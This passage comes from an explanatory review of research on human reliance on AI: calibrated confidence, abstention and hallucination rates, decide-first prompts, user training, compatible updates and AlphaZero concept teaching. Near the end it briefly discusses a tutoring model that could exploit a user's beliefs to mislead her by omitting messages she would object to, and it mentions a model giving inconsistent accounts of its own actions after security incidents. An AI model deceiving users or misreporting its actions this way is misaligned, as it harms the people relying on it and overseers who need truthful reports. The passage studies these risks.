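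The researchers used the interviews to compile a catalogue of 12 kinds of information and 60 actions people would take in response to it. Some actions happen within the system, such as opening a patient's record or asking for more information about the AI. Others happen outside it, such as calling a pharmacist or talking to a parent. The rest are changes in what a person believes. One doctor, asked what they would do if they knew which variables the model had used, said they would probably trust the application more, but admitted that this was "not an active verb".

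The experiments on reliance suggest caution about that last kind of action, since more trust often means accepting more wrong advice too. The catalogue is more useful for the other kinds, because it lets a developer state in advance what an explanation should lead someone to do. For example, a developer might expect a list of the drugs the system took into account to prompt a doctor to call the pharmacist when one is missing. Researchers could test this by leaving a drug off the list in some cases and counting how often doctors call.

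Mansi and colleagues haven't shown that explanations designed this way lead to better decisions. Their participants described what they would do with a non-interactive mock-up, and people who say they would call the pharmacist may not do so on a busy ward. The researchers also interviewed only people who would use such a system, although the decisions affect patients and students. A patient can't override the recommended dose, but might want to know enough to ask for a second opinion.

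## Signalling uncertainty and teaching people how a system behaves

Someone who reads an explanation still has to work out whether the answer is likely to be right. A system can help more directly by showing how confident it is, or by declining to answer. Training people before they rely on a system can also improve their mental models of it, and a few researchers have tried to use the AI itself to teach them.

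### Where a confidence signal comes from

Developers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. For a short answer, they can read off the probability the model assigns to its words. They can also prompt the model to give a percentage, or run the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 runs name the same city, the confidence is 70%, but 20 runs take 20 times as much computation as one.

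The raw numbers are often too high, so developers correct them using questions with known answers. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw score z by a constant T:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Suppose a raw score of 2.2 corresponds to 90% confidence, but only 75% of such answers are right. Dividing the score by a temperature T of 2 lowers the confidence to 75%. This improves calibration but keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so the signal is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

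Showing people an AI's confidence doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked participants to predict people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants who saw the AI's confidence were better at judging when to rely on it, but their final predictions were no more accurate. Steyvers and colleagues' reworded explanations likewise helped people judge when to doubt the AI without improving their answers.

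Expressing uncertainty in words can also help. For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim, Vera Liao and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions and gave most of these people a fictional AI search engine to help. When the engine's answers contained phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

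A phrase such as "I'm not sure" is informative only if it appears more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Steyvers and colleagues' rewording experiment met that condition by tying the wording to the model's internal confidence. A developer who put the phrase in front of every answer would teach people to ignore it or to doubt correct answers too.

### Declining to answer

A model can also decline when its confidence is too low. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs c points and declining scores 0. Answering is worthwhile on average if

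p − c · (1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Many benchmarks deduct nothing for wrong answers, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is one reason models guess.

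The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall that does penalise wrong answers. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

This is how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't have the full answer. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

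Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The firm's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With this score and the hallucination rate, a reader can estimate what a user would get from 100 of these questions.

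| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Argon rarely gives a wrong answer, but half the time it doesn't give a full one. Opus 5.5 gives about 17 more right answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. Argon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does clearly more harm than a right answer does good, as with a drug dose but perhaps not a pub quiz.

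A model can have a low rate even if it can answer few questions correctly. The very small LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would score 0%.

A model can signal uncertainty by declining to answer, but this warns users only when it actually declines. When GPT-6.2 Astra lacks the full answer, it gives a wrong one 59% of the time, and users get no such warning. Someone who has learned from Argon that a model usually has the answer when it gives one would be badly misled by Astra.

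The rate also changes between model versions. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2. It can also change with reasoning effort within a single model. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

Developers' own figures may measure something else under the same name. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. The 2% and 51% figures come from different tests, although a customer who saw both could reasonably conclude that one was wrong. Artificial Analysis tests what a model can recall, whereas a chatbot with web access could look up many of the answers.

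### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A decide-first prompt requires people to give their own answer before they see the AI's. A triage nurse, for example, would enter Level II and only then see that the assistant recommends Level III. She can then compare the assistant's recommendation with a judgment she made independently.

Suppose the nurse and the assistant each choose correctly between two levels 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases, they agree on the right level in 64 and on the wrong one in 4, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. They disagree in the other 32, which need a second look. If she sees the recommendation first and tends to go along with it, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the level is right.

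Real people don't always make good use of their disagreements with an AI. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. They may have become attached to their own answers after recording them.

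Deciding before seeing the AI's advice didn't slow the radiologists down, which surprised the researchers, but the radiologists found the advice less useful. Buçinca and colleagues, whose cognitive forcing experiment included a decide-first design, likewise found that people disliked the designs that most reduced overreliance. A hospital can require its staff to use an unpopular design, but a chatbot company has little reason to adopt one when its customers can switch to a competitor.

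The prompt also needs a question that the person can answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a 20-page report can't write a provisional version first. They could decide in advance what a good report must contain, but that is a weaker check.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Training aims to give people reusable rules, such as "don't trust it on night-time photos". *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) automates the search for such rules with an algorithm that looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI too much or too little. A language model describes each group in words, and people then practise on examples from the group and get feedback.

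In one experiment, participants looked for traffic lights in poor-quality road images with help from an AI. Training the participants raised their accuracy with the AI by about 5% without slowing them down. Training didn't clearly help on general questions answered by a chatbot. Participants who got advice on when to rely on the AI, but no training, did worse than those who got neither, possibly because they had trouble deciding whether to believe the advice.

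The experiment measured whether people made better decisions, which is what matters in practice, but it didn't directly test whether they could predict the AI's errors. Someone could learn to be careful with dark images without knowing which of them the AI gets wrong.

Practice with feedback doesn't always work by itself. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' study got feedback after every case and still accepted many wrong recommendations. A rule such as the one about night-time photos probably helps because people don't have to discover the pattern themselves from a few dozen scattered errors.

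General courses in AI literacy are easier to offer than training on one system, but there is less evidence for them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (2025), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 LSAT problems with an AI's help and estimate their own scores. Participants overestimated their scores by four points on average. Those with more AI literacy were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. This correlation doesn't prove that learning about AI makes people overconfident, because confident people may be more interested in AI. It is still a reason to test a course by its effect on people's judgement rather than by a quiz on how neural networks work.

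Few experiments test people again weeks after training, so it is mostly unknown how long the benefits last. The closest evidence comes from training against misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with more than 11,000 people. Text and video lessons could still work after a month, the effect of a game seemed to fade faster, and reminders helped. Recognising manipulation is a different skill from predicting an AI's errors, but a single lesson on either will probably need refreshing.

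### When an update makes the lesson wrong

People can also remember a lesson perfectly after it has stopped being true. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and its users less so. They measure how well an update fits what people have learned by

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

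Suppose the old version is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user has learned exactly which ones. She accepts its answers in those cases and handles the other 20 herself, getting 14 right, so 94 decisions are correct. The new version is right in 85 cases, but these include only 70 of the original 80, so its compatibility is 87.5%. If she carries on as before, she now gets 70 + 14 = 84 right, which is 10 fewer than before, even though the AI is right in 5 more cases.

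Few users know a system that precisely, so a real loss would usually be smaller. Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. They proposed penalising the model during training for new errors in cases that the old version got right, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat.

Their experiments used simple classifiers. A chatbot has no fixed list of cases, so its developer would first have to choose which questions to include. A simpler remedy is to tell users what has changed. Most people would find a note that the new version guesses more often more useful than a report of a higher benchmark score.

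### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Training of this kind passes on what researchers already know about a system. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead tried to teach people ideas that only the system had learned. They extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four of the world's best players. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

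AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search that looks ahead. For each position, the search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers assumed that AlphaZero prefers a line because it has more of something, such as active pieces, and looked for a pattern v in the network's activations that captures this. They chose the v with

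the smallest Σ |v_i| such that v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred line, and z⁻ is the list at the same step in a worse line. Keeping the sum small favours a pattern that uses few activations. An all-zero v would also satisfy the condition as written, so something else has to exclude it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

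To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They also tested the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In the layer they mainly used, the inequality held for between 76% and nearly 100% of new examples, depending on the set of concepts.

Most of the patterns were useless for teaching, so the researchers screened them in two steps.

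1. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and then took a test on others. For comparison, the researchers also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
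2. They tested whether the concept was new. They tried to rebuild its pattern from activations recorded on 17,184 positions from human games, and then from the same number of positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both steps. The second step shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but it doesn't show that no person ever had the idea. Schut and colleagues note that part of one concept, a bishop move that provokes a weakening pawn advance, is familiar from human play. The move's purpose seemed new, because the weakness made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later.

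The grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts below are inferred from the percentages in the preprint.

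| Player (anonymised) | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

The players' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The preprint describes no control group, so the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The players may also have learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero gives up material more readily than people do. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would have helped to separate these explanations, and the researchers had used such a comparison for the student network.

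The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. This was a simulatability test with experts who could work out an idea from a few examples, and a beginner shown the same lines would probably learn nothing.

Chess also makes the teaching unusually safe, because strong programs can check whether a move is good. The researchers hope doctors can one day learn from a diagnostic system in the same way. But if the system is wrong, a doctor who learns to predict its answers will learn its mistakes too.

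### Letting the model do the teaching

AlphaZero can't talk, so its students had to infer everything from its moves. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, and colleagues have since proposed using a language model's ability to hold a conversation, an approach they call agentic interpretability (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*). The model takes the initiative in explaining itself over several turns, works out what the user knows and adapts its explanations accordingly, so that the user's mental model of the system improves.

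Suppose a shop owner has given an AI agent access to her email. An ordinary chatbot waits for her to ask how it works. A system of the proposed kind might infer from an earlier remark that she expects it to ask before sending anything, and correct her. It could then show her three draft messages and ask her which ones it would send without permission. Any mistake she made would indicate what to explain next.

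So far this is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiment. Its examples are hypothetical, including a model trained on a software project's whole history that guides its developers, and a chess tutor that sets puzzles just beyond a player's current ability.

One objection is that information about a user's beliefs could also help a system mislead her. The system could tell the shop owner what she wants to hear and leave out the messages she would object to. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may not suit deceptive models, and that methods that inspect a model's internals are better for high-stakes cases. They argue that most advanced models did not consistently show severe deception, so people should learn what they could from them while that remained true. They also suggest questioning a model while researchers change its activations, because this would make it harder for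 a deceptive model to give consistent answers.

That suggestion might help a laboratory, but the shop owner can't change any activations. She also faces a more ordinary problem. As the paper acknowledges, models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do. After the cybersecurity incidents, Claude Mythos 5 gave different answers about whether its actions could do harm depending on how investigators phrased the question. A tutor like that could teach its students something false without intending to deceive them.

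The best protection is probably to test whether the student can predict the system's behaviour. If the shop owner can predict which messages the agent sends, the lessons worked, but if she feels well informed and predicts badly, they misled her. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar test. Such a test would miss any behaviour that the tester didn't think to include, and it assumes that the agent behaves the same way afterwards.

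Such tests are expensive because every conversation takes a different course and people start with different knowledge. The paper recommends using language models to simulate students during development. Hong and Roth's AI judge was a poor substitute for people, so a method that works on simulated students still needs to be tested with real ones.

### The case for behavioural science throughout development

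Most of these measures had an effect that their designers might not have expected. Radiologists asked for fewer second opinions when they decided first, and advice without training made people perform worse. Behavioural scientists argue that developers should routinely look for such effects. A 2026 open letter in Wellcome Open Research makes this case in the most detail, and Starling Insights' *The Missing Discipline in AI* (2026) summarises it.

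The letter argues that safety work concentrates on accuracy, bias and security while the effects of repeated use go largely unexamined. An accurate system can still encourage overreliance, weaken people's confidence in their own judgement or discourage them from seeking help elsewhere. The risks are greatest in areas such as health, education and social support, where people return to a system often and trust it. The letter recommends that developers and funders

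- make the effect on people's behaviour a core part of evaluation
- involve behavioural scientists at every stage of development
- pay for this kind of evaluation explicitly
- develop shared benchmarks for it
- make collaboration between disciplines routine.

AIhub's *Governing the rise of interactive AI will require behavioral insights* (2026) applies the idea to regulation, and the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) argues that behavioural science can also improve how developers build the models.

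The letter's call for more behavioural science comes from behavioural scientists, who stand to benefit from it. The letter also says that acting early is likely to cost less than repairing harm later, which is plausible but hard to show before anyone has tried both. The shared benchmarks it recommends may miss the effects it warns about, because a benchmark gives every model the same questions, while those effects develop over months and differ from person to person.

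Some longer studies show effects that a single session would miss. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed to the decline.

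A long-term study of training would need at least two comparisons. If people predict a system's answers less accurately six months after a course, they may have forgotten the lesson, or the system may have changed. To tell these apart, researchers could train half of the participants and, within each half, keep some people on the original version while the others receive the updates. Every month, all participants would predict the system's answers to new questions, and researchers would also record whether they accept its wrong answers.

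Such a study would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two groups, a study needs about

n = 16 · s² / d² people per group

where s is the typical spread of scores within a group. If people's prediction scores vary by 12 points and training adds 3, each group needs about 256 people at the end. If 30% drop out over six months, that means recruiting about 366 per group, or nearly 1,500 for all four. Companies test product changes on far more people than that. But outside researchers can't keep a commercial chatbot from changing, so they would need its developer to leave an old version running for the length of the study.
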